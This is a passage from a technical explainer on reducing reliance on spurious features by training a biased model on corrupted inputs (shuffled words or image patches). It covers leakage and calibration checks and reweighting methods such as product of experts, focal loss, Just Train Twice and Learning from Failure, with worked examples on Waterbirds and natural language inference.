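The average is 73%. The simple model scored only 16% on these examples, even though it also saw both sentences, so the edits had not introduced an obvious new giveaway. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a full model can use the premise even when its training data contain strong cues in the hypothesis. They describe the accuracies as consistently above 70%, but accuracy was below 50% for the change from neutral to entailment.

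A hypothesis-only model's accuracy shows how much a model *could* gain from the hypothesis, but not how much an ordinary model relies on it. The full model was 18 points less accurate on the edited examples than on the normal test set. This drop may come partly from reliance on the hypothesis and partly from the edited examples being harder.

This also affects what the main model can learn. An example that the biased model classifies correctly may still teach the main model something about premises. Giving all such examples little weight reduces the nuisance's influence, but may also discard useful training data.

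### How much meaning survives scrambling

In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) trained models on intact pairs from MultiNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI, and tested them on shuffled ones. They made 100 shuffled versions of each pair, moving every word in both sentences from its original position. The larger version of RoBERTa labeled 90.6% of intact pairs correctly. For 98.7% of pairs, it correctly labeled at least one of the 100 shuffled versions.

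The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because a model guessing at random would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 attempts. A more informative result is that when RoBERTa classified the intact pair correctly, it also gave the right label to an average of 71% of the shuffled versions.

People found the task much harder. Two experts in natural language inference labelled 200 shuffled pairs, all of which RoBERTa had classified correctly. One expert scored 58% and the other 38%, while guessing would give about 33%. A corruption that makes text look meaningless to a person may therefore still leave information that a model can use.

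But a correct label does not prove that the model recovered the meaning, since shuffling preserves the nuisances. Sinha and colleagues' SNLI figures imply that RoBERTa was right on about 71% of all shuffled pairs, barely above the 70% that Feng and colleagues' model achieved from the hypothesis alone. The comparison is rough because the two models had different training data, but nuisances could explain most of RoBERTa's success.

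Sinha and colleagues also found signs that some grammar survives shuffling. They compared the parts of speech around each word in a shuffled sentence, such as an adjective beside a noun, with the usual ones in the training data. The closer the match, the more often transformers gave the right label. Older types of network did not show this pattern. Sinha and colleagues suggest that transformers may partly rebuild a sentence from what they have learned about each word's usual neighbours.

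Training can also make RoBERTa uncertain about shuffled pairs, as negative augmentation does for images. The share of pairs with at least one correctly labelled shuffled version fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, while accuracy on intact pairs stayed at about 91%. A model that gave every shuffled pair the same label would also score about a third on this measure. As with images, the network may only have learned to detect the shuffling.

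#### Models that learn from shuffled text

Sinha and colleagues used shuffled text only to test these models, whereas a biased model trains on it and may adapt. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) cites several studies in which models pretrained on shuffled text still performed well. Here too, the good performance may come from the words themselves rather than from recovering their order.

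Restoring the original sentence is a more direct test. In *Language Re-generation*, Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues (2026) used versions of GPT-2, a small language model by current standards, that had been trained only on scrambled English. They then trained one of these models on 100,000 pairs of fully shuffled and original sentences. It restored about 23% of sentences exactly on transcribed speech, where sentences averaged about 12 words.

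The model recovered more than the count of exact matches suggests. Mohammadi and colleagues also scored the grammatical links between words, such as which noun is the subject of which verb. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the shuffled sentences scored 0.18 and the restored ones 0.51. But on sentences from books, which averaged 47 words, the model restored almost none exactly and instead wrote fluent sentences that differed from the originals. Shuffling is therefore a weaker corruption for short sentences, including many hypotheses, than for long ones.

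Larger models can sometimes find the meaning without restoring the order. In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, Kang, He and colleagues (2026) gave twelve language models every wrong order of each of 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and asked for the right order and an explanation. The models restored 12% to 31% of the expressions without written reasoning, and the best model reached 62% with it. People restored 47% to 89%, depending on the script.

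The models often gave plausible explanations even when they got the character order wrong. In one case, the scrambled characters stood for "city", "topple", "state" and "topple" again, from an idiom that describes a woman of extraordinary beauty. Given the same input, DeepSeek-V3 explained the idiom correctly, while the smaller Qwen-3-8B described the fall of a city or country.

Fixed expressions are easier to recognise than new sentences because a model may have memorised them. Kang and colleagues found that models restored common expressions more easily, but often failed on these too. Recovery also varied by script, averaging 25% for simplified Chinese, whose characters usually have their own meanings, and 6% for Korean, whose syllables give weaker clues. English words resemble Chinese characters in this respect, so the Chinese result is probably the better guide to shuffled English, though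 only a rough one.

#### Scrambling letters instead of words

Powerful models can undo the scrambling of letters within each word, even though it may look like a stronger corruption. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled every letter of every word in recent news sentences and asked language models to restore them. GPT-4 reduced the number of single-character edits needed to reach the original by at least 95%. Weaker models did almost as well as GPT-4 when the first and last letters of each word stayed in place, but much worse as the scrambling became more severe.

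*Word Form Matters* (2025) finds that language models rebuild scrambled words mainly from their letters rather than from the surrounding sentence. Letter scrambling is therefore a poor way to corrupt semantic content. The words stay in order, so a model that can decode them recovers the whole sentence. If it can't, it may lose word overlap and negation along with the meaning.

#### Evidence that order still matters

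Modern language models are sensitive to word order. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares the internal representations that different models form of the same 750 sentences, using a score that is higher when two models treat the same sentences as similar. The score was 0.47 when both models received intact sentences and 0.44 when one received paraphrases. It fell to 0.22 when one received scrambled sentences, almost the same as for plain lists of words.

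Scrambling had little effect in the first layer of the networks, where representations mostly reflect which words are present, but the difference between intact and scrambled sentences grew in the middle layers. Scrambling therefore removes much of what these models normally extract from a sentence. But the measure covers sentence content in general, and a label may depend on only a small part of it, such as two words in the pair about the man who is asleep or awake.

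### Judging a corruption together with its reader

Formally, a semantic corruption must prevent any reader, however capable, from recovering the meaning, so the definition does not depend on the biased model. Shuffling meets this standard in the Jon and Bob example if both original sentences are equally likely.

In most sentences, one word order is more plausible than the others. If the shuffled words are "the", "the", "ate", "dog" and "biscuit", only one arrangement describes a normal event, so a model that knows about dogs and biscuits can infer the original order. Shuffling such a sentence makes its meaning harder to recover but doesn't remove it, and how much meaning leaks depends on the model that reads the result.

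A corruption that works with one biased model may therefore fail with a stronger one. Puli and colleagues used BERT for their language experiments. A much larger language model could predict more accurately by recovering more of the sentences' meaning. This higher accuracy would be misleading, because the main model would then learn to avoid useful semantic features.

Choosing a weak biased model limits this leak but can cause nuisance loss. A model that only adds up a score for each word cannot reconstruct a sentence, though it can still learn that "not" often goes with contradiction. But it cannot detect that the premise and hypothesis share words, so it would miss word overlap even though shuffling had preserved it.

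## Training the biased model and checking what it learned

Training the main model requires one number from the biased model for each example, the probability of the correct label given only the nuisance. An ordinary training run on corrupted inputs is enough to produce this number. It is harder to show that the biased model relies on the nuisance and little else, and that its probabilities are well calibrated.

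### From corrupted inputs to probabilities

Each time an image comes up in training, the program corrupts it with new random noise, for example by shuffling its squares again. It then adjusts the model to lower the loss −log p(y | T), where y is the image's original label. A single fixed shuffle would also break up the bird, but the network would see the same picture in every epoch (pass through the data) and could memorise it more easily. Masks and filters aren't random, so they don't protect against memorisation in this way.

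After training, the program corrupts every training image again and records the probability that the biased model assigns to the image's label. If the corruption is random, this probability changes from one draw to the next. Proposition 1 uses the average of the weight p(y) / p(y | T) over the draws, so the program should average the weights rather than the probabilities. Suppose two labels are equally common, and the model assigns an image's label a probability of 0.8 after one shuffle and 0.2 after another. The weights are 0.625 and 2.5, which average 1.56. Averaging the probabilities first would give a weight of 1.

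Estimated weights can also change the overall share of each label. Puli and colleagues correct this with a second weighting. If waterbirds made up 55% of the weighted data instead of 50%, they would multiply each waterbird's weight by 50/55.

For Waterbirds, Puli and colleagues trained the biased model, a fairly small convolutional network called ResNet-18 that was pretrained on ImageNet, for 20 epochs on 3,020 images. The main model had the same architecture. For the X-rays, they trained for 25 epochs on 18,000 images. When they used corruptions with Just Train Twice, they stopped training the biased model earlier than the main model, at epoch 60 of 300 on Waterbirds and at epoch 2 or 3 of 5 on sentence pairs.

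### Capacity, stopping time and memorisation

A biased model that trains on intact images must be kept from learning to recognise the bird. According to *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023), researchers usually do this with small networks, strong penalties on large weights, short training, and loss functions that favour easy examples. All of these methods need precise tuning, for which researchers use group labels. On Waterbirds, the final worst-group accuracy was 79% when the first model's training stopped at exactly the right moment, compared with 68% without early stopping.

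Corrupting the inputs makes the choice of network matter less. Puli and colleagues contrast patch shuffling with an earlier method that uses small filters to restrict a network to local features. Those filters must be very small, because a deep network with 3-by-3 filters already detects whole shapes. With shuffling, the patch size limits how large a feature the network can detect, so any standard network can serve as the biased model.

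A large network can still memorise its corrupted training images, and its weights then leave the spurious correlation in place. A simulation in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) shows why this is hard to notice. The inputs contain a core feature that always matches the label and a spurious feature that matches it 90% of the time but is easier to learn. When the inputs contain nothing else, the model first learns the spurious feature, then switches to the core feature because it has no other way to fit the exceptions. When each input also contains its own random detail, the model uses that detail to memorise the exceptions, so it can fit them without the core feature. Bayat and colleagues prove that in this second case, a linear model with enough data and enough random detail classifies every training example correctly but follows the spurious feature on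 almost every new one.

Shuffled photographs also contain a lot of accidental detail, which a biased model can memorise. Its predictions on its own training images can therefore hide a bias that its predictions on new images reveal. *FairDropout* (2025) reports signs of such memorisation in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which hair colour correlates with gender. Switching off fewer neurons was enough to change a prediction when the example came from a minority group. *Combating Unknown Bias with Effective Bias-Conflicting Scoring and Gradient Alignment* (2021) explains that memorised bias-conflicting examples score close to zero when a debiasing method measures conflict with the bias as one minus the biased model's probability for the correct label.

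Cross-fitting avoids this. Puli and colleagues divided the training data into five equal parts and computed each part's weights with a model trained on the other four. This takes five training runs, each on 80% of the data. In the original Waterbirds, about 45 of the 56 waterbirds on land would remain in each run, and the background would still predict the label about as well as in the full data.

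Pezeshki and colleagues train only two networks, each on a random half of the data. On intact images, held-out prediction alone is not enough because each network would still classify roughly half of the minority examples correctly, so they also change training labels to match confident held-out mistakes. With two classes, a held-out prediction made with probability p replaces the label with probability 2p − 1, so a 90% confident mistake changes the label 80% of the time. These changes make both networks rely more on the bias. With a good corruption, held-out prediction should be enough without changing any labels.

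### Testing for semantic leakage

Checking whether a biased model used the background or the bird requires data in which the label is independent of the nuisance, here the background. Researchers can corrupt these data, train a new model on part of them, and test it on the rest. Because the background doesn't predict the label in these data, any accuracy above chance must come from semantic features that survived the corruption.

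Puli and colleagues did this for patch shuffling on Waterbirds, where guessing scores 50%. The last column compares each score's margin over chance with the margin on full images.

| Side of the squares (pixels) | Accuracy on balanced data | Share of the full image's margin |
|---|---|---|
| Full image | 86% | 100% |
| 112 | 76% | 72% |
| 56 | 73% | 64% |
| 28 | 64% | 39% |
| 14 | 58% | 22% |
| 7 | 57% | 19% |

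Biased models trained on the original, correlated data with 14-pixel or 7-pixel squares reached at least 85% accuracy. They would have reached 57% or 58% using the birds alone, so they must have relied mostly on the background. Reducing the squares from 14 to 7 pixels removed almost no further semantic information. What remains at that size may be plumage colour, which shuffling cannot remove.

The test requires training a new model on the balanced data. Evaluating the existing biased model on that data is less informative. If it always predicts the label associated with the background, it will score 50% even when traces of the bird have shifted its probabilities and distorted the weights.

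A low score shows only that one network, trained on a certain amount of data, failed to find the bird. The network should be at least as capable as the biased model and train on a similar number of examples. Getting enough examples is difficult when some combinations of bird and background are rare. For example, selecting equal numbers from all four groups of the original Waterbirds training set would leave only 224 images. The test split must also be large, because guessing on 200 images often scores anywhere from 43% to 57%.

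The main drawback is that balancing requires nuisance labels for some of the data, which semantic corruption was meant to avoid. Labeling a few hundred examples may be practical even when labeling the whole training set isn't. But the test still balances only the recorded nuisance. If waterbird photographs also came from better cameras, a model could beat chance by using their sharpness, and its score would look like leakage.

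#### Checks without nuisance labels

Labels for semantic features allow a different test. In a nuisance-varying family, the semantic features are independent of the nuisance within each label, so an ideal corruption reveals nothing about them within a label either. Someone who knows the species in each Waterbirds picture could train a model to distinguish gulls from ducks using only the shuffled pictures of waterbirds. Accuracy above chance would indicate that shuffling left some semantic information, though in real photographs it might only reflect the background, because gulls appear more often over the sea.

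A person can check the biased model without extra labels by inspecting the images that received the largest weights. Clear pictures of birds on unusual backgrounds suggest that the model works as intended, while small, blurred or oddly posed birds on their usual backgrounds suggest that it learned to use features of the bird itself. People can also check whether they still recognise the corrupted objects. This can show that a corruption fails but not that it works, because networks can use traces that people miss.

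### Testing for nuisance loss

If the biased model does no better than chance on held-out corrupted data from the training distribution, the data may contain no spurious correlation, or the corruption may have erased the nuisance. Accuracy alone can't distinguish the two. Chance here means the accuracy of always predicting the most common class, which is 77% in the original Waterbirds because most of its training images show landbirds.

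A small set of nuisance labels can show whether the corruption has erased the background. It has if the recorded background predicts the label and the corrupted image does not. To detect partial erasure, one can train a second biased model on the corrupted image together with the recorded background and compare the two models' loss on held-out examples. If adding the recorded background lowers the loss, the corruption has removed useful information. This can happen even when the biased model's accuracy is above chance. Perfect knowledge of the background would give at least 90% accuracy on either version of Waterbirds, so a biased model at 85% may have missed part of it.

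Without nuisance labels, one can compare different corruptions. Suppose a biased model scores well above chance when the words of each sentence pair are shuffled, but not when the premise is hidden. Hiding the premise has probably removed a cue such as word overlap, though the first model could instead be using meaning that survives the shuffling. One can also plant a nuisance by adding a faint tint to 90% of the waterbird images and 10% of the others, then check whether the biased model learns the tint from the corrupted images. If it does, the corruption preserves tints, but it may not preserve the nuisances already in the data.

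Puli and colleagues argue that a corruption that destroys all the information in the input does little harm, because a biased model that performs at chance leaves the main model no less robust than one trained with ERM. This is clear for reweighting, where every weight becomes 1. Just Train Twice is less safe, because a biased model that always predicted "landbird" would lead it to give extra weight to every waterbird, whatever its background.

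### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that labels given 90% probability are correct 90% of the time. Deep networks tend to be over-confident, and cross-fitting does not fix this, because a network that memorised its training folds may still assign far too high a probability to its predictions on the held-out fold.

The cost of such errors is the subject of work by Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*. They assume, as in the nuisance-varying family, that the nuisance z and the semantic features x* are independent given the label. If all labels are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

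P(y | x) ∝ P(y | z) P(y | x*),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The best ordinary classifier multiplies the evidence from the background by the evidence from the bird. Dividing by P(y | z) leaves the bird's evidence alone. Weighting each example by 1/p_b(y), where p_b is the biased model's probability, performs this division. It changes how often each label occurs with a given input, so the best main model for the weighted data gives probabilities proportional to P(y | x) / p_b(y). If p_b is wrong, the main model divides by the wrong amount.

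Suppose again that the background matches the label 90% of the time and the bird's shape matches it 80% of the time. The table shows the probability that the best main model gives to the label indicated by the background.

| Biased model's probability for that label | Bird favours the same label | Bird favours the other label |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (under-confident) | 96% | 60% |
| 90% (correct) | 80% | 20% |
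| 99% (over-confident) | 27% | 2% |

With the correct value, the main model predicts the bird's label in both cases. At 60%, some of the background's influence remains, and the model predicts the background's label when the two conflict. At 99%, the correction is too strong, and the model doesn't predict a label that both features support. The model predicts the right labels as long as the biased model's probability is between about 69% and 97%.

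Xiong and colleagues' Theorem 1 describes this tolerance for two equally common labels. It applies to the set of examples to which the biased model gives the same probability l for one of the labels. The calibration error is the distance between l and that label's actual frequency in the set. Debiasing performance is the share of the set on which the best main model chooses the label favoured by the semantic features. Under the theorem, if the true P(y | z) varies little within the set, debiasing performance declines as the calibration error grows beyond a threshold.

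The threshold depends on how certain the semantic features make the label. In the example, it is 21 percentage points for under-confidence (from 90% down to 69%) and about 7 points for over-confidence. If the bird's shape matched the label only 60% of the time, the safe range would shrink to 86–93%. Calibration should therefore matter most in tasks such as language inference, where even people often disagree about the right answer.

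Theorem 2 concerns accuracy on data like the training set. The main model rejects the most likely label given the full input x exactly when the biased model assigns that label a higher probability than its probability given x. This holds because, with two labels, P(0 | x)/p_b(0) exceeds P(1 | x)/p_b(1) exactly when P(0 | x) exceeds p_b(0).

Debiasing is meant to produce some of these rejections. When bird and background conflict in the example, the background's label has a probability of 69% given the full input, but a calibrated biased model assigns it 90%, so the main model follows the bird. This lowers accuracy on the training distribution, where the background is usually right. An over-confident biased model that assigns 99% also exceeds the label's 97% probability when both features agree, so the main model rejects the label then too, and the resulting errors lower accuracy in every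 setting. Calibrating an over-confident biased model can therefore improve accuracy on both familiar and shifted data.

### Two ways to calibrate, and what they gained

Temperature scaling divides the network's raw output scores by a single number, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence. With two labels, for example, a temperature of about 2.1 lowers a probability of 99% to 90%. The most likely label never changes, so temperature scaling does not affect Just Train Twice, which uses only the list of misclassified examples.

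Dirichlet calibration is more flexible. It takes the logarithms of the probabilities, applies a matrix W and an offset b, and converts the result back:

p̃ = softmax(W ln p + b).

It can correct a model that overestimates a particular label, and it can change which label ranks first. Both methods fit their parameters by minimising cross-entropy.

Bayat and colleagues combine held-out predictions with a similar correction. They record how often each true label occurs with each held-out prediction and use these frequencies to adjust the probabilities. If only 85% of the images that a model classifies as waterbirds are waterbirds, a 99% predicted probability of "waterbird" becomes about 84%.

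Xiong and colleagues tested calibration on MultiNLI and on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. Some of their biased models received only the hypothesis or only the claim, which is a form of masking. Another used hand-made measures of word overlap, and a fourth was a BERT model trained on just 2,000 full sentence pairs. The table gives the accuracy of the main model, with weights of 1/p_b, on test sets where the nuisance is misleading.

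| Biased model's input | Test set | Ordinary training | No calibration | Temperature scaling | Dirichlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 | 56.5% | 60.8% | 61.5% | 63.8% |
| Claim only | FEVER-Symmetric, version 2 | 63.9% | 65.2% | 65.4% | 68.2% |
| Hypothesis only | Pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier got wrong | 76.8% | 78.4% | 78.6% | 78.9% |
| Hypothesis only | Pairs that contradict common word patterns | 72.6% | 77.1% | 77.9% | 80.8% |
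| Word overlap | HANS | 61.2% | 68.4% | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Full pairs, small sample | HANS | 61.2% | 64.7% | 65.8% | 68.2% |

Calibration helped in every row, and Dirichlet calibration never did worse than temperature scaling. It also reduced miscalibration more. For the claim-only model, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies fell from 7.1 points to 6.2 with temperature scaling and to 1.7 with Dirichlet calibration.

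Several of the gains are no larger than the variation between training runs, so their consistent direction is better evidence than any single row. Better confidence estimates may not be the only cause of the gains, because Dirichlet calibration also raised the word-overlap model's accuracy from 54.8% to 69.9%.

Accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs changed as Theorem 2 suggests. The word-overlap model was over-confident, and calibrating it with the Dirichlet method raised the main model's accuracy from 82.5% to 83.7%. The hypothesis-only model was under-confident, and calibrating it the same way lowered the main model's accuracy from 83.1% to 82.5%.

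Calibration did not always help. One method lets the main model learn how much weight to give the biased model on each example, so its best solution no longer divides by p_b. Calibration lowered that method's accuracy on HANS from 65.5% to 62.7%. On photographs, with a BagNet as the biased model, the gains were small and inconsistent. Xiong and colleagues suggest that this is because people rarely dispute whether a picture shows a bird, so debiasing can tolerate more calibration error. Calibration may therefore matter less on Waterbirds than on sentence pairs.

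Calibration cannot repair a bad corruption. It brings the biased model's output closer to the true p(y | T). If T still shows the bird, a perfectly calibrated model will use the bird. It therefore makes sense to test for leakage and nuisance loss before calibrating.

| What went wrong | How it shows | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The model memorised its training images | Near-perfect accuracy in training, much lower on held-out images; almost equal weights | Compute weights on held-out folds; draw new corruptions in every epoch |
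| The model stopped too early or is too weak | Held-out loss is still falling, or a larger network does much better without more leakage | Train longer or use a larger network |
| Semantic features survived | A new model beats chance on balanced, corrupted data | Use smaller squares, a larger mask or another corruption |
| An unrecorded nuisance looks like leakage | Accuracy on balanced data stays high however strong the corruption | Look for other differences between the classes and balance those too |
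| The corruption erased the nuisance | Chance-level accuracy, although a nuisance record predicts the label | Weaken the corruption or choose another kind |
| The corruption lost part of the nuisance | Adding the nuisance record lowers held-out loss | Choose a corruption that preserves the missing part |
| The model is over-confident | Labels given 99% probability are correct much less often; a few examples have enormous weights | Use a temperature above 1 or Dirichlet calibration |
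| The model is under-confident | Labels given 60% probability are correct much more often | Use a temperature below 1 or Dirichlet calibration |
| The model favours one label | Its average probability for that label differs from the label's real share | Use Dirichlet calibration, then restore the label shares in the weights |
| The weights depend on a lucky shuffle | The same image gets very different weights from different draws | Average the weights over several draws |

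## Using the biased model to train the main model

Puli and colleagues combined corrupted inputs with four existing training methods, and Kuang and colleagues combined them with Learning from Failure and other methods. In the first four methods and Learning from Failure, the main model trains on intact inputs with their original labels, and the biased model only changes how strongly each example affects the main model.

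Below, p_b(y) is the probability the biased model assigns to label y given the corrupted input T(x), and p_m(y) is the probability the main model assigns to y given the intact input x. Ordinary training minimises the average of −log p_m(y), where y is the correct label. After training, the main model runs without the biased model.

### Importance weighting

Nuisance-randomised distillation (NURD), which Puli and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses the weights of the nuisance-randomised distribution, p(y) / p_tr(y | z). With corrupted inputs, T(x) replaces the nuisance z. The user trains the biased model, freezes it, computes one weight for each training example, and then trains the main model to minimise the average of

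[p(y) / p_b(y)] × (−log p_m(y)).

The 2021 paper also tried to create nuisance-randomised data directly, by training a generative model of p(x | y, z) and using it to produce new images that paired birds and backgrounds at random. On Waterbirds, classifiers trained on these images did no better than chance on real photographs, perhaps because the generative model had too little training data.

NURD originally has a further step, distillation, which looks for a representation r(x) of the input that maximises

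E[log p(y | r(x))] − λ I(y; z | r(x)).

Both terms are defined on the nuisance-randomised distribution. The second is the penalty described earlier, a mutual information weighted by λ. It is zero when z provides no information about the label beyond what r(x) already provides. Puli and colleagues found that this search can get stuck on representations that contain only the nuisance and noise. They therefore used a stricter penalty, which penalises any dependence between the nuisance and the pair of label and representation, and estimated it with an additional network.

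Corrupted inputs make distillation unnecessary. T(x) depends only on x and random noise, so it contains no information about the label that x lacks. If T(x) replaces z, the penalty for the intact input is already zero, and only the weighted training remains.

### Product of experts

A product of experts multiplies the predictions of several models. Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, used one to combine a biased model with a main model. The combined probability of label k is

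p_c(k) = p_b(k) p_m(k) / Σⱼ p_b(j) p_m(j),

and the main model minimises −log p_c(y). Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *A Win-win Deal*, write the combination more compactly as softmax(log p_m + log p_b).

In ordinary training, the gradient on the main model's raw score for the correct label has size 1 − p_m(y). When training uses the normalized product of p_m and p_b, the size is 1 − p_c(y). If the biased model is almost certain of the correct label, p_c(y) is usually close to 1 and the example has little effect on the main model. If the biased model gives every label the same probability, p_b cancels out and the example has the same effect as in ordinary training.

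Without the denominator, the loss would be −log p_b(y) − log p_m(y). Only the second term depends on the main model, so the main model would train exactly as in ERM. The formula in the appendix of Puli and colleagues omits the denominator, presumably by mistake, since they say they follow the training procedure of Mahabadi and colleagues, whose formula includes it.

Mahabadi and colleagues gave the biased model either the hypothesis alone or hand-made measures of how similar the premise and hypothesis are. In the corrupted version, it receives the sentence pair with its words shuffled or its premise hidden. The biased and main models can train at the same time and share some layers, such as the one that converts words into numbers. The biased model's loss must not update the shared layers, or they would learn to represent the nuisance for the main model as well.

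#### Why the product recovers the semantic prediction

In a nuisance-varying family, z and x* are independent given the label and together contain everything the input reveals about it. Bayes' rule then gives

p(y | x) = p(y | x*, z) ∝ p(y) p(x* | y) p(z | y).

Applying Bayes' rule to the last two factors gives p(x* | y) ∝ p(y | x*) / p(y) and p(z | y) ∝ p(y | z) / p(y). Therefore

p(y | x) ∝ p(y | x*) p(y | z) / p(y).

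Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so training moves p_c towards p(y | x). If the biased model is correct, p_b(y) equals p(y | z). The product then matches p(y | x) only if

p_m(y) ∝ p(y | x) / p_b(y) ∝ p(y | x*) / p(y).

When all labels are equally common, this is p(y | x*), the prediction from the bird alone. Otherwise, p(y | x*) is still divided by p(y). In the original Waterbirds, where 23% of training images show waterbirds, the main model's odds for "waterbird" would be about 3.3 (77/23) times as high as p(y | x*) implies. Adding log p(y) to the main model's scores after training corrects this.

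Importance weighting leads to the same target, because it also divides p(y | x) by p_b(y):

p_m(y) ∝ p(y | x) × p(y) / p_b(y) ∝ p(y | x*).

Here the p(y) in the weight cancels the p(y) left over in the product. Xiong and colleagues also point out that the two methods have the same optimum, though they leave p(y) out of both.

Both results assume conditional independence, which does not hold for real photographs of seabirds and waterfowl. For these photographs, dividing p(y | x) by p(y | z) gives a quantity proportional to p(x* | y, z), which still depends on the background.

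Mahabadi and colleagues also multiply the predictions of several biased models, each built for a different nuisance. One could do the same with biased models built using two corruptions that preserve different nuisances. But if both models detect the same background, the main model has to cancel the background's influence twice. When labels are equally common, its target becomes proportional to p(y | x*) / p(y | z), so it would treat water as evidence against a waterbird.

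### Debiased focal loss

Mahabadi and colleagues adapted their other method from focal loss, which reduces the weight of examples that a classifier already predicts well. Their version uses the biased model's confidence instead of the classifier's own. As *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) writes it, the loss for one example is

−(1 − p_b(y))^γ log p_m(y).

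If γ is 0, this is ordinary training. A larger γ reduces the weight of examples that the biased model gets right. Mahabadi and colleagues set γ to 2 in all their experiments without tuning it. When there are several biased models, they average the outputs instead of multiplying them, so two models that detect the same nuisance do not double the correction. As with the product of experts, the corrupted version changes only the biased model's input.

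The method assumes that the main model has little to learn from examples the biased model predicts confidently and correctly. Unlike the product, its target is not generally p(y | x*). Suppose there are two equally common labels and the background matches the label 90% of the time. With γ = 1, the matching examples get a weight of 0.1 and the others 0.9. The two groups then have equal total weight (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9), so the background no longer predicts the label. With γ = 2, the weights are 0.01 and 0.81, and the background matches the wrong label in 90% of the weighted data.

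How much this matters depends on how reliably the semantic features predict the label. If the bird always determines the label, the best prediction is the same under any positive weights. If the bird's shape matches the label only 80% of the time, the best classifier for the weighted data predicts against the background label, giving it a probability of only 31% even when the bird's shape indicates the same label.

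Language inference has three labels, which makes γ = 2 more reasonable. Suppose that, given the hypothesis, one label has a probability of 70% and the other two have 15% each. After weighting, the first label makes up 45% of the data with γ = 1 and 23% with γ = 2, which are about equally far from the 33% that would balance the labels.

### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice (JTT), by Liu and colleagues, ignores the biased model's probabilities and uses only its mistakes. It collects the misclassified training examples in an error set E, then trains the main model from scratch to minimise

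λ Σ_{i in E} ℓᵢ + Σ_{i not in E} ℓᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the ordinary loss on example i. In practice, the program shows each example in E to the main model λ times per epoch and every other example once. With λ = 1, this is ERM.

The original method assumes that its first model makes mistakes because it relies on the nuisance. In their version, Puli and colleagues train this model on corrupted inputs, and E contains the examples whose corrupted copies it misclassifies. If the model predicts from the background alone, E consists of the bias-conflicting examples.

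JTT treats a label to which the biased model gives a probability of 0.51 the same as one with 0.99, and it has no formula for λ. In the example with two equally common labels and a 90% nuisance, λ = 9 would balance the data. Puli and colleagues used λ = 100 on Waterbirds and λ = 6 on MultiNLI. If the biased model used only the background, E would contain about 240 Waterbirds images. Repeating them 100 times would produce 24,000 images against 4,555 others, so the background would indicate the wrong label about 84% of the time. The method can probably still work because the bird itself determines the label.

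Liu and colleagues replaced each image in their Waterbirds error set with a random one of the same bird type and background type. Worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%, so the choice of individual images seems to matter much less than the total weight of each group.

However, the set should not change often during training. Replacing it every 20 epochs with the main model's own current mistakes gave a worst-group accuracy of 72.1%, compared with 88.6% for every 50 epochs. This is probably because a main model that has begun to recognise birds makes mistakes for reasons other than the background.

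### Learning from Failure

Learning from Failure (LfF), by Nam and colleagues, weights each example by comparing the losses of the two models:

W = log p_b(y) / [log p_b(y) + log p_m(y)].

The weight is close to 1 when the example is much harder for the biased model than for the main model, and close to 0 in the opposite case. For each batch of examples, the program updates the biased model, then updates the main model using the weighted cross-entropy.

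The original biased model is trained on intact inputs, so its loss has to keep it biased. Nam and colleagues use generalised cross-entropy, (1 − p_b(y)^q) / q, whose gradient is that of ordinary cross-entropy multiplied by p_b(y)^q. With q = 0.5, for example, this factor is 0.95 when the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and 0.32 when the probability is 0.1. Training therefore gives relatively more weight to examples that are already easy for the model. The model captures the nuisance only if the nuisance is easier to learn than the semantic features.

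Kuang and colleagues keep the losses and weights but train the biased model on corrupted inputs. The method then depends less on which feature is easier to learn, because the biased model has little access to semantic features. This matters most for bias-neutral examples, which get little weight if the biased model learns those features. In their test on coloured digits, most of which had no misleading colour, corruption substantially raised the weights of the bias-neutral examples.

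W can also be erratic when both models fit an example well. If their losses are 0.001 and 0.01, W is either 0.09 or 0.91, depending on which model has the smaller loss, although both give the correct label a probability close to 1. *Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias* (2023) argues that the measures used to stabilise such weights also distort them, and proposes weights based on focal loss that do not need these measures.

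### One example through all five methods

Suppose there are two equally common labels, and the main model currently gives the correct label a probability of 0.6. The biased model gives that label 0.9 on a bias-aligned example, 0.5 on a bias-neutral one and 0.1 on a bias-conflicting one. The product of experts has no explicit weight, so for it the table shows the size of the gradient on the correct label's score, which would be 0.4 in ordinary training.

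| Method | Bias-aligned | Bias-neutral | Bias-conflicting | Conflicting divided by aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 0.56 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Product of experts (gradient) | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 12 |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 81 |
| JTT, λ = 100 (Waterbirds) | 1 | 1 or 100 | 100 | 100 |
| JTT, λ = 6 (MultiNLI) | 1 | 1 or 6 | 6 | 6 |
| LfF | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 4.8 |

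The importance weights are 0.5/0.9 and 0.5/0.1. For the product of experts, the combined probability of the correct label in the aligned case is

(0.9 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.93,

which leaves a gradient of 0.07. In the conflicting case it is 0.06/0.42, or 0.14, which leaves 0.86. The LfF weights compare the main model's loss of 0.51 with a biased loss of 0.11 or 2.30.

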